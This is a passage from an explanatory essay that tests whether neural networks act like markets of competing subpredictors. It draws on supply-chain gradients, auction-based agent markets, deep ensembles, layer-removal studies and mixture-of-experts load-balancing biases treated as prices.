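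The match also holds for the weights, which training changes. Suppose the plastic maker can adjust its process, so that y = wx with w currently at 3. Raising w slightly yields 2 extra tons of plastic per unit of w, worth 24 dollars at 12 dollars a ton. Backpropagation also gives dz/dw = 24. If every firm treats the posted prices as given and adjusts its own process a little in the direction that raises its profit, the whole chain carries out gradient training. The firms correspond to a network's layers, and the goods to the numbers that pass between them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the pricing rule also holds when firms trade many goods at once, provided that who supplies whom stays fixed.

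These are prices of goods, however, not of bets that pay 1 if an event happens. The price of plastic measures how much the final output would change with a little more plastic, so we can't interpret it as anyone's probability. A network's derivatives describe possible changes to the network, unlike its logits, which describe possible answers.

The example's derivative is correct, but the example also has an economic flaw, because trading would never settle at 12 dollars a ton. At that price, the box maker pays 72 dollars for plastic and sells the boxes for 36. It would do better to buy nothing, or to buy far more, since 20 tons would cost 240 dollars and make 400 boxes.

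For prices to settle, the firms' production processes must not have increasing returns, and Wentworth's production formulas all have diminishing returns. For example, if the box maker produced 12√y boxes from y tons of plastic and the chain had 3 tons of gas, there would be 9 tons of plastic at 2 dollars a ton. The box maker would pay 18 dollars, earn 36, and make less profit with any other amount. By contrast, *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) points out that we can treat any neural network as a game with its units as the players, but that the loss generally lacks the convex shape that would guarantee convergence.

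Wentworth's derivation also assumes a market at equilibrium, with firms too small to affect prices. Wentworth describes a market away from equilibrium as following an unusual variant of gradient descent. *A market is a neural network*, a looser statement of the same idea, lists the need for capital among the things it leaves out. That omission matters because the budget test is about capital.

### What the equivalences leave out

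Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a deep market can reproduce what certain neural networks compute. The theorem covers fully connected networks, in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. It assumes each layer applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The proof treats the numbers in each layer as a state of the world and the next layer's operation as an action. The pool contains an agent for every possible setting of a layer's weights, but only the agents whose weights match a layer of the network are given money. Bids can't exceed wealth, so every other agent has to bid zero, and the agents that match the network's layers act in the right order.

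The agents in this market do not compete. The proof encodes the finished network in the distribution of wealth, and the auctions only read it out. The same method could turn a cake recipe into a market, with one rich agent for each step. The theorem shows that markets are flexible enough to represent networks, but this gives no reason to think that training a network produces a market inside it.

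The resemblance between networks and markets would mean more if trading could discover the right distribution of wealth. The paper states that its market learns through its own payments and not through backpropagation, but it doesn't prove that the market would arrive at the network's weights. It also acknowledges that trying out agents blindly is less efficient than a search guided by gradients, and that the market has to store many more agents than the network has parts. It suggests mixed systems, such as one that normally uses backpropagation and turns to a market only when a change in the network's structure seems worthwhile.

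The supply-chain result has a related gap, because Wentworth's argument assumes that no buyer is large enough to influence the price. If each layer is a firm, the next layer is the only possible buyer of its output. A sole buyer can offer far less than the goods are worth, because the seller cannot sell to anyone else.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, simulated a chain of trades to test what happens when buyers have no rivals. Each agent buys work in progress, translates it between one pair of languages at a small cost, and resells it. A completed translation task earns 1 dollar. When each translation step had only one agent, buyers without rivals bid close to zero. Earlier agents then couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left still more buyers without rivals, and the whole network failed. Second-price auctions,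 in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid, kept the network running only if the organizers added money, up to 0.88 dollars at one step.

Adding competitors with slightly different costs fixed the problem. With two agents per step, two of the four bidding methods kept the market stable, and with four agents per step, all four methods did. The market then found a route that cost 0.04 dollars in total and skipped a direct translation step that alone cost 0.50 dollars.

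Backpropagation works even in a chain with one buyer at every step, because the chain rule of calculus determines the derivative passed to each earlier layer, and none of it is bargained over or held back. A supply chain gets the same numbers, as correct prices, through competition, which the network doesn't have.

The supply chain has no budgets either. The price of plastic is 12 dollars whether the box maker is rich or nearly bankrupt, because the calculation doesn't include any firm's wealth.

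### Honest bids and shared losses

Many market rules exist because participants can gain by misreporting what they know. In an ordinary auction, an agent that values an unlocked box at 8 does best to bid just above its nearest rival. The price then understates what the box is worth to that agent, so the agent that unlocked it earns too little. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bids 5, the agent pays 5 whether it bids 6 or 8. Bidding 6 saves nothing and would lose the box to a rival who bid 7, so the agent might as well bid its true value.

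In a chain of such auctions, if the seller receives the highest bid and the buyer pays only the second highest, the market has to create the difference. Chang and colleagues give the example of two agents, one who values an item at 1 and bids 100, and another who values it at 2 and bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing, and neither agent can gain by changing its own bid. The seller still receives 100 for an item worth at most 2, which is a market bubble.

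Chang and colleagues solve this by including at least two agents with each skill. The two highest bids then match, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. They prove that if every agent bids its true value, no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, and the agents together choose the best possible sequence of actions. Gemp and colleagues object that competition between exact copies also eliminates all profit, so self-interested agents would have no reason to take part, and prefer rivals that differ a little.

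The parts of a network may not need any of this. Chang and colleagues point out that backpropagation adjusts all of a network's weights toward a single shared objective. They compare this to a command economy, in which a central authority directs production. Backpropagation also directly calculates the effect of changing each weight, so it doesn't rely on reports that could exaggerate a weight's usefulness.

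This weakens the case for expecting a market to develop inside a network. Ngo argued for markets because subagents can manipulate a plain average by adjusting their reports. But a component trained only to reduce the shared loss has no private score to improve by manipulation. Training could still produce larger structures with aims of their own, and these might benefit from prices, but nothing in the mathematics of backpropagation indicates that such structures form.

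### Neurons as traders

*Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) offers the best reply to this objection, a model in which every neuron does have its own objective. The model is a heavily simplified description of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Each neuron receives spikes from other neurons through weighted connections called synapses. It fires if the total weight of the synapses that deliver a spike exceeds a threshold.

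A neuron that fires receives a reward equal to the usefulness of firing times the amount by which its total input exceeded the threshold. A chemical signal such as dopamine could indicate the usefulness, which may be negative. The neuron's score is this reward minus a penalty for large weights, which reflects the resources that strong synapses use up. The neuron learns by adjusting its weights to raise its score.

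Balduzzi's main theorem is that the score, like the logarithmic score used to train language models, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest reports. The theorem assumes that a small increase in a weight won't suddenly make the neuron fire in harmful situations. If this assumption holds, the best value of each weight summarizes the outcome to expect when the neuron and the sender fire together.

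With one choice of cost, the formula is

weight = η × (average of usefulness when both neurons fire, counting all other cases as zero),

where η sets how cheap large weights are. Suppose η is 1, the two neurons fire together 30 percent of the time, and the average usefulness on those occasions is 2. The best weight is then 0.6. An observer who knew the cost formula could therefore treat the weight as a forecast.

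The model has two markets. In the one inside each neuron, the synapses are the traders. Each synapse invests in a weight and receives a share of the neuron's reward or loss when the two neurons it connects both fire. Successful synapses gain weight and therefore influence, which comes close to passing the budget test. One version of the cost formula is closely related to the market maker that produces the softmax formula.

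In the larger market, the neurons are the traders. Balduzzi measures a neuron's usefulness by how strongly the neurons that receive its spikes depend on them. The neuron can't measure this directly, so its payment is an estimate based on the spikes it receives through feedback connections. Balduzzi describes this as passing incentives backward, where backpropagation passes errors. The idea comes from an earlier learning rule whose weight changes match those of backpropagation on average, but Balduzzi's rule differs from that earlier rule in several ways.

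The model worked on two simple tasks. One network learned to predict where a moving target was heading, and 98 percent of its responses were correct. Another learned to move the center of its vision onto an object, with 95 percent correct. When Balduzzi let only the output neurons learn, accuracy fell only to 95 and 93 percent, but the networks responded far less often. Correct responses per 1,000 time steps fell from 672 to 243 in the first network and from 207 to 80 in the second. The feedback weights also closely matched the forward weights, so the neurons' estimates of their own usefulness were accurate.

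In Balduzzi's network, the weights are forecasts and the parts receive payments, but most of the neurons forecast their usefulness to their neighbors rather than the answer the whole network is meant to predict. They would be subpredictors only if the two coincided. Balduzzi also built the separate objectives into the neurons. The experiments show that a small network can learn this way, but not that backpropagation creates such objectives in a network that starts without them. Balduzzi left open whether the analysis would help explain deep networks.

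### How well built markets perform

Chang and colleagues tested their auctions on a walk along a row of positions, with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a limit of 20 steps. One kind of agent moved the walker left and the other moved it right. Without duplicate agents, no version of the auction learned the best route. In two versions, bids fell almost to zero, as they later did for Gemp and colleagues' sole buyers. In the third, a bubble formed in which the left-moving agent outbid the right-moving one. With duplicates, the most successful version learned to pass the final reward back along the row, and its bids were close to the true value of each position.

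The method also worked on a larger problem, in which the agents had to correct rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognize the digits. The agents chose two of six corrections for each image and succeeded about 93 percent of the time.

In a third task, the researchers moved the reward from one goal to another. The market adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and a smaller share of its weights changed. Chang and colleagues propose that local payments let the agents learn separately, but they describe the evidence as suggestive. In all these experiments, each agent's bidding rule was a small neural network that learned by gradient descent, so the market used backpropagation rather than replacing it.

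More recent markets use language models as agents. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), all agents share the same unchanging model and differ only in their instructions. One instruction specifies when an agent wakes up, and another specifies what it does. Of the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts, pays the previous winner and collects any reward. Every agent pays rent between tasks. Rich agents produce modified copies of themselves, and corrected versions replace agents with negative wealth. These societies have 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute.

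On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, a society built on the model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in its best run. Its average over several runs was 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent scored by a single agent with the same model and no restrictions on its role. In financial research, however, the society averaged 52.5 percent against 45.0 for a single agent. When the task was to cut the cost of moving data between computing centers, it reached an average cost of 673, compared with 930 for a program that evolves code without a market.

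Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5 percent to 48.0 without the auction, to 33.5 without copies of rich agents, and to 26.0 without corrected versions of failed agents. So most of the benefit appears to come from evolutionary search for better instructions, and relatively little from the bidding.

The bidding is also simple. A new agent receives a bid slightly above its current competitors' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act, and keeps that bid as long as it survives. Its wealth determines whether it survives but doesn't limit the bid. During testing, the researchers turn off all payments, so the auction becomes a fixed order of priority. Gemp and colleagues say these agents "are not economic actors", because they don't adjust their behavior to earn more.

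Each agent in Gemp and colleagues' market combines a fixed language model with a small network that learns how much to bid. In one test, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to gather evidence for an answer. The market succeeded on 73.4 percent of tasks, compared with 48.4 percent for a single agent using the same model. A single agent with a stronger model reached 78.8 percent at about ten times the cost. But when the market's agents learned to bid by another standard method, the market succeeded on only 40.0 percent.

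On difficult mathematics problems, a similar market scored 74.8 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for the model with a single attempt and 72.6 percent when a central program decided whether to keep working. In both tests, the market relied on a central assessor, a language model that scored the current situation for the agents. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) observe in *MarketBench* that earlier market systems work when agents can estimate their own costs accurately, but language models are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success.

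An agent in these markets has a balance that carries over from one task to the next, and it can run out of money and disappear. It waits while another agent acts. In the markets with learned bids, it can also bid less than its estimate of the work's value. A unit in an ordinary network has no balance to spend and makes no bids, and it processes every input regardless of what happened on the last one.

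## Experiments on ensembles

Most people who combine neural networks train several separately and average their forecasts rather than build a market. Two claims about such ensembles bear on whether networks resemble markets: that several separately trained networks predict better together than alone, and that a single trained network already works as an ensemble inside. Only the second is about the inside of one network, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

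### How deep ensembles reduce error

The standard method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They started several copies of one network from different random weights, trained each on the whole training set in a different random order, and took a simple average of their predicted probabilities. Researchers call the result a deep ensemble. An older method gives each member its own random sample of the data, but this made the forecasts worse, probably because each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

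On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network misclassified 22.2 percent of images. The error fell to 20.5 percent with an ensemble of two networks, 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten. The average loss fell from 0.96 with one network to 0.81 with five and 0.79 with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first few networks.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, explain the improvement with the Brier score, another common measure of error. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. For an equally weighted average,

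ensemble's score = members' average score − variance of the members' forecasts.

Suppose Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.8, Ben puts it at 0.4, and it rains. Ana's score is 0.08 and Ben's is 0.72, so their average score is 0.40. Their average forecast of 0.6 scores 0.32. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of their forecasts, summed over rain and no rain, and it would have been the same on a dry day. If Ana and Ben had agreed, averaging their forecasts would not have improved the score.

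Averaging logits similarly lowers the loss that networks minimize in training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that the improvement again depends only on how much the forecasts differ. For Ana and Ben, it is about 0.09 whether or not it rains. However, both results compare the ensemble with its average member, and a single member can still do better than the ensemble, as Ana did on the rainy day.

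Random starting weights produce useful differences between networks. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared independently trained image classifiers with variants of a single classifier, such as versions saved earlier in the same run or copies with slightly altered weights. The independent networks had almost unrelated weights and classified many images differently despite similar accuracy, while the variants mostly gave the same answers. In one test, networks trained to recognize objects classified pictures of digits. A measure of disagreement, which is zero when all predictions match, was 0.384 for independent networks and at most 0.155 for variants of one network.

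A single larger network can provide much of the same benefit. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with one wider network, and both had a Brier score of 0.084. Their gains over a single small network also tended to occur on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 across the test set, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles. Therefore, one can't tell from the quality of a network's forecasts whether it combines several forecasts internally.

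### Ensembles of language models

For language models, how an ensemble compares with a larger network depends on how much fresh text is available. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) allowed only 200 million tokens of training text and asked what would work best with unlimited computing power. They trained increasingly large single models and estimated from the trend that an infinitely large one would have a loss of 3.43. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, the estimated limit was 3.34, and an ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43.

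Kim and colleagues then trained one model of the same size to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement and also reached a loss below 3.43. Although the model learned from the forecasts of eight models, the training procedure did not require it to contain eight separate forecasters.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage when models read the same 100 million tokens up to 40 times. Ensembles of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models with the same training budget. In a simplified mathematical model, the error of an ensemble with E members is

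shared error + individual error / E.

The shared part of the error includes mistakes that come from the training text, which is the same for every member. Adding members does not remove this part. The individual part comes from each member's random features. It grows when a model is trained on the same text too many times, so an ensemble can benefit from longer training than a single model can.

Outside this regime of heavily repeated text, a larger single model usually still does better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and trios of language models with single models of the same total size or training compute, and most of the ensembles had a higher loss. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. In one family, a tenfold increase in model size led to a drop of about 31 percent in the part of the error that averaging removes and about 42 percent in the rest.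 If both trends continue, an ensemble will eventually be the better use of a large compute budget.

The members need to be trained separately for this to work. Models that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63 percent less than models trained fully separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding members for disagreeing. The members differed more, but each forecast less accurately, and the two effects largely canceled out.

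Models from different companies share mistakes too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied 67 leading models from 21 providers. On open-ended mathematics, every model failed on 5.2 percent of the questions, although a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3 percent. Combining models rarely beat the best one unless a strong signal showed which model to use for each question. Choosing members for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles selected this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. The largest gain in correct answers was 2.6 per 100 questions.

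### Weights that depend on performance

A deep ensemble clearly passes the forecast test, because each member is a complete forecaster that anyone can consult separately. The ensemble's forecast equals the opening price of a market whose traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, but its weights never change, so it fails the budget test. The language-model ensembles of Kim, Yang and their colleagues average logits instead, as a market of traders with exponential utility does, and their weights are also equal and fixed.

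A deep ensemble has the same weaknesses as Ana and Ben's fixed average on the price and exploitation tests, because neither its weights nor its members respond to the combined forecast or to a persistent error.

Weighting members by their past accuracy brings an ensemble closer to passing the budget test. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes a simple version for three language models that grade student work. Each model's weight is inversely proportional to its typical error on earlier marks from the same university, so a model that is usually off by 5 points gets twice the weight of one that is off by 10. This weight is a reward for accuracy, but it changes only when someone recalculates it, whereas a trader's wealth changes with every bet.

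Performance weights are most useful when some members are much better than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, so shifting weight toward that model would have helped. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a weight based on a model's overall record can't identify the questions that only that model gets right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

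Weights that behaved exactly like wealth would probably make a deep ensemble's predictions worse. Suppose one of five ImageNet networks has an average loss just 0.001 lower than each of the others, and we update the weights by Bayes' rule after every image. After 10,000 images, its weight is exp(10), or about 22,000, times each of the others'. The ensemble is then in effect one network, and its loss has risen from about 0.81 to about 0.96, the level of a single network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues likewise distinguish Bayesian averaging, which gradually selects the single best model, from ensembling, which combines models into something better than any of them.

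A trader's wealth measures how well it forecasts alone, but an ensemble needs members with different errors. Kim and colleagues found that the best training settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. The ensemble did better when each member made more passes over the training text with weaker regularization, and so fitted its peculiarities more closely. This lowered the estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. In a market, these members would lose their money to models trained to forecast well alone.

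Stacking avoids the problem by choosing the weights that minimize the error of the whole combination. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to deep ensembles. Stacking resembles the market in which traders bet on a whole set of past cases and settle them together, since both search for the best mixture. But ordinary gradient descent can find the stacking weights without traders or prices.

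### Whether one network is an ensemble inside

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made the best-known case that a single network already contains an ensemble. A residual network consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total, as the layers of a transformer do. If the input is x and the first two blocks compute f₁ and f₂, the result is

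x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths. Veit and colleagues studied an image classifier with 54 blocks, which has about 18 quadrillion paths, and proposed that these paths behave like the members of an ensemble.

They tested the idea by deleting blocks from the trained network. In an older kind of network without a running total, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the residual network, deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference, though the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution mattered a little more. The full network misclassified about 6 percent of images. The error rate rose gradually to around 20 percent after ten deletions and was much higher after twenty. It also rose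 gradually as they swapped more blocks around.

Most of the training signal traveled through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, although these were only 0.45 percent of all paths. When Veit and colleagues trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, it did as well as the original. *Multi-Residual Networks*, also from 2016, reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42 percent, compared with 6.37 percent for a 110-layer network with the same number of weights.

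Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, so each step trains a slightly different smaller network. One can view the finished network as an average of a very large number of these smaller networks, which all share weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with a method that keeps switching off random neurons when forecasting and averages the results. The deep ensembles did better at classifying images. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters instead, the dropout method still gave some confident answers. Fort and colleagues also found that the smaller networks made by dropout stay close to the network they come from.

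Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", and the differences matter for the forecast test. The paths share blocks, and training adjusts all the blocks together to reduce one loss. The paths also have no separate outputs that add up to the result, so an observer can count them but can't read a forecast from each one. Suppose f₂ replaces negative numbers with zero, x is 2 and f₁(x) is −3. If we send 2 and −3 through f₂ separately, we get 2 and 0, which sum to 2. The network instead adds them first and sends −1 through f₂, which gives 0.

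The gradual loss of accuracy is evidence of redundancy, but a system can be redundant without containing many forecasters. A suspension bridge loses strength gradually as someone cuts its cables, even though no cable could work as a bridge by itself. The remaining parts of a network may also compensate for a missing one.

Ensembles of separate networks provide further evidence against the claim that a trained network resembles a market of competing subpredictors. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, four small language models did better than one model with the same total number of weights. If the large model had gained everything that averaging can offer, dividing the weights among four models should not have helped so much. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that dividing one wide network into several independent ones improved results when the memory budget was large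 enough. It contrasts these independent networks with the subnetworks inside one network, which are closely connected and train together.

### Removing layers from language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) revived the ensemble interpretation in a more careful form in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They estimated how the loss of language models depends on the number of layers. One part of the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve that part.

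Averaging would explain this pattern. Suppose each layer estimates the same change to the residual stream, with independent error. The error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of layers. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is inversely proportional to the number of layers. In one model, the middle layers also made small changes of similar size for 99.6 percent of tokens. If the layers were instead taking steps along a smooth path, doubling their number would in theory eventually cut this part of the loss to about an eighth.

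Liu and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, and they suggest that layers may form groups with different functions. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle". Averaging may happen within each group. The layers in the first group would then estimate an intermediate result rather than the next token, so they would not be subpredictors.

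In direct tests, some layers mattered far more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Removing a few of the layers, such as some early ones in Qwen, made little difference. Removing certain others sharply lowered scores on mathematics problems or programming tasks, although models had been fairly robust to layer removal in earlier tests that only involved classifying text. An average over dozens of similar forecasters would not depend so heavily on one of them.

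*No Free Swap* (2026) compared two tests of whether a layer is redundant: copying one layer over another and exchanging the two. In some models, the results differed enough to change which layers seemed safe to remove.

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) tested whether the effects of removing layers add up. If each layer contributed to the logits independently, removing two layers would change the logits by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. The actual change differed from that sum by 50 to 70 percent. Removing two neighboring layers also tended to increase the loss by more than the two separate removals combined.

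These results count against treating the layers as independent forecasters, or as niche traders who place the same order at every price. Later layers respond to earlier ones, as the price test requires, but this is weak evidence for a market because the later steps of any calculation also respond to earlier ones.

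## Mixture-of-experts layers

If one member of an ensemble is good at law and another at medicine, it would help to weight them differently for each question. A mixture of experts does this with a small component, called the router, that weights several parallel subnetworks, called experts, separately for each input. Because engineers build this division into the network, it is the most obvious place to look for competing subpredictors.

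### Experts that predict the answer

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced the design in 1991. Each of their experts predicted the target directly. For an input x and a possible answer y, Rushing (2025), in *Peirce in the Machine*, writes the combined forecast as

h(y) = G₁(x) f₁(y) + G₂(x) f₂(y) + …

Here fᵢ(y) is the probability that expert i assigns to y, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router assigns to expert i for input x. The weights sum to 1, so the forecast is a linear pool whose weights change with the input.

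Suppose x is a weather map, and the router gives Ana a weight of 0.6 and Ben a weight of 0.4. Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.3, so the mixture's forecast is 0.60. If it rains, backpropagation scales the correction to each expert by

Gᵢ(x) × fᵢ(rain) / h(rain).

This comes to 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, the same shares of the wealth they would hold after one day of Kelly betting. Backpropagation also raises the router's score for Ana on similar maps, in proportion to the gap between 0.8 and her current weight of 0.6, and lowers Ben's score by the same amount.

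The experts therefore compete for cases. The expert that best predicts one kind of case gets most of the training on it, improves further, and has a higher weight the next time such a case comes up. The others learn little from these cases and improve on different ones.

This design passes the forecast test, because anyone can read each expert's forecast. It partly passes the budget test, because success raises an expert's weight. But the router calculates new weights from each day's map, so Ana's 0.8 is not a balance she carries into the next day. If the next map shows a snowstorm, her weight may be close to zero however well she has done on rain. The experts also don't receive the combined forecast before making their own. It affects them only through training, where it appears in the formula for their corrections.

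### Why input-dependent weights help

Mixtures of experts often predict better than Bayesian averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability. Rushing finds this surprising because theorems show that Bayesian averaging is optimal in an important sense. Rushing's explanation is that the theorems only compare predictors within a fixed class, and a mixture of experts can leave that class. It has greater functional capacity, meaning it can represent more kinds of patterns.

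For example, suppose the right answer is the absolute value of x, and that one expert predicts −x and another predicts x. A router that uses the first expert for negative inputs and the second for positive ones gets every answer right. If the weights are instead fixed at w and 1 − w for every input, the average prediction is (1 − 2w)x, which is a straight line and so can't fit the right answers on both sides of zero.

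Rushing measures capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line in a plane can separate three well-placed points however someone labels them, but no set of four points allows this, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. Rushing considers mixtures that use one expert for each input, where each input is a single number. If the n experts come from a class of VC dimension m that includes every shifted copy of its members, the mixture has a VC dimension of at least n × m.

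The general upper limit that Rushing cites for an ensemble of n members is also roughly n × m, so the theorem doesn't show that every mixture has more capacity than every ensemble. Many ensembles, though, fall well short of that limit. For a more direct comparison, Rushing generated points on either side of a curve and trained classifiers that can each draw only a straight boundary. When the true boundary was straight, Bayesian averages and mixtures of two to four experts did about equally well. As the curve became more complicated, the accuracy of the Bayesian averages fell to slightly better than chance. The mixtures stayed fairly accurate, though the one with two experts got somewhat worse.

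Rushing acknowledges that the advantage would probably disappear if the Bayesian average contained the right kind of models to begin with. The argument is therefore about what one can build from simple parts, and it applies to markets too. The price in a market of Kelly bettors is a Bayesian average, so if every trader's forecast is a straight line, the price at any time is also a straight line. Rushing classifies sports betting markets as ensembles because the price averages everyone's wagers. A market could escape this limit if its traders bet only on the inputs they understood. In the example above, the first trader would accept the market price for positive x and the second would accept it for negative x, and the price would be right everywhere. These traders would divide the inputs among themselves by abstaining, while the router in a mixture-of-experts layer divides them centrally.

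### Experts inside language models

Mixture-of-experts layers usually replace the feed-forward parts of the transformer in a modern language model. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) describes how such a layer processes a token, which reaches the layer as a vector, or list of numbers.

1. The router compares the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, which gives every expert a score.
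2. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.
3. The router selects the few experts with the highest weights, and the others do no work on this token.
4. Each selected expert processes the token's vector and outputs a new vector.
5. The layer multiplies each output by its expert's weight and adds up the results.

The sum then joins the residual stream.

If a layer has four experts and uses two for each token, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give softmax weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the router selects experts 1 and 2. Many models then rescale the selected weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 2. Real layers are larger. OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model whose developers released its weights and many of its training checkpoints, has 16 mixture-of-experts layers with 64 experts each and uses eight per token in every layer.

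These experts output vectors, whereas those of 1991 output forecasts. Later layers transform the sum of the vectors before the network makes any prediction. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) convert an expert's vector into contributions to the logits, which shows which tokens the expert promotes. They consider the method unreliable in early layers, where the vectors mostly build up features for later use. The method is more informative in late layers, but an expert's contribution to a logit still doesn't determine a forecast, for the same reason that applies to any other part of a transformer. A modern mixture-of-experts layer therefore doesn't pass the forecast test just because it contains parts called experts.

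Mixture-of-experts layers are now standard in large models. Han and Zhong list recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that use them, and Herbst and colleagues call them the dominant choice for scaling language models. Models with public weights that use them include DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, GLM-4.7-Flash and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Developers use them to reduce computation. One version of Qwen3 has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it needs about a ninth of the calculation that a conventional network of the same size would.

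Wyeth's objection that mixtures of experts are not worth the resources they require is therefore wrong as a description of current practice. But their success is not evidence for Ngo's side, because companies adopted them to save computation, and they can do that without the experts holding rival beliefs or negotiating.

### Charging for crowded experts

An uncontrolled router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, so their outputs become more useful and the router favors them even more. The rest stay poorly trained, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers therefore add a mechanism that spreads tokens more evenly across the experts.

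The most common one is a penalty, or auxiliary loss, on top of the ordinary training loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its usual form as

λ × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …),

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of selections that go to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and a perfectly even load, the part after λ is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with full weight, it is 4. The drawback is that backpropagation now has two aims, and a change that evens out the load can make the forecasts worse.

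Another approach is a capacity limit, which caps the number of tokens each expert processes from each batch of training text. Excess tokens typically skip the layer. Han and Zhong also describe a 2021 method that ran a shortened auction to spread the tokens evenly, but they consider it too slow to repeat in every layer for every batch.

DeepSeek uses a method that takes less computation. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every expert that received more than its share of tokens and raises the bias of every expert that received less, by a small step that is typically 0.001.

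A negative bias works like a charge for using an expert. In the example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a bias of −2.5 on expert 1 lowers its score to −0.5, so the router selects experts 2 and 3. The bias affects only the selection. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that in DeepSeek-V3 the biases do not enter the weights on the outputs, so the layer would still weight experts 2 and 3 by their original scores of 1 and 0.

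Han and Zhong show that the biases act as prices in the problem of assigning tokens to experts to maximize the total score, where every token gets the same number of experts and every expert gets the same number of tokens. Suppose there are two experts with room for one token each. Token A has a score of 0.9 for expert 1 and 0.2 for expert 2, while token B has scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Both tokens score higher with expert 1. Subtracting a price between 0.2 and 0.7 from expert 1's scores moves B to expert 2 and leaves A where it is. The total score, before subtracting the price, is then 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the opposite assignment.

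The bias update finds such a charge without solving the whole problem. Each batch lowers one bias by 0.001 and raises the other by 0.001, so the gap between them reaches 0.2 after 100 batches, and B then switches. Economists call the lowest charge that works a shadow price. It equals the gain from moving one place from expert 2 to expert 1, which would let both tokens use expert 1 and raise the total score from 1.5 to 1.7.

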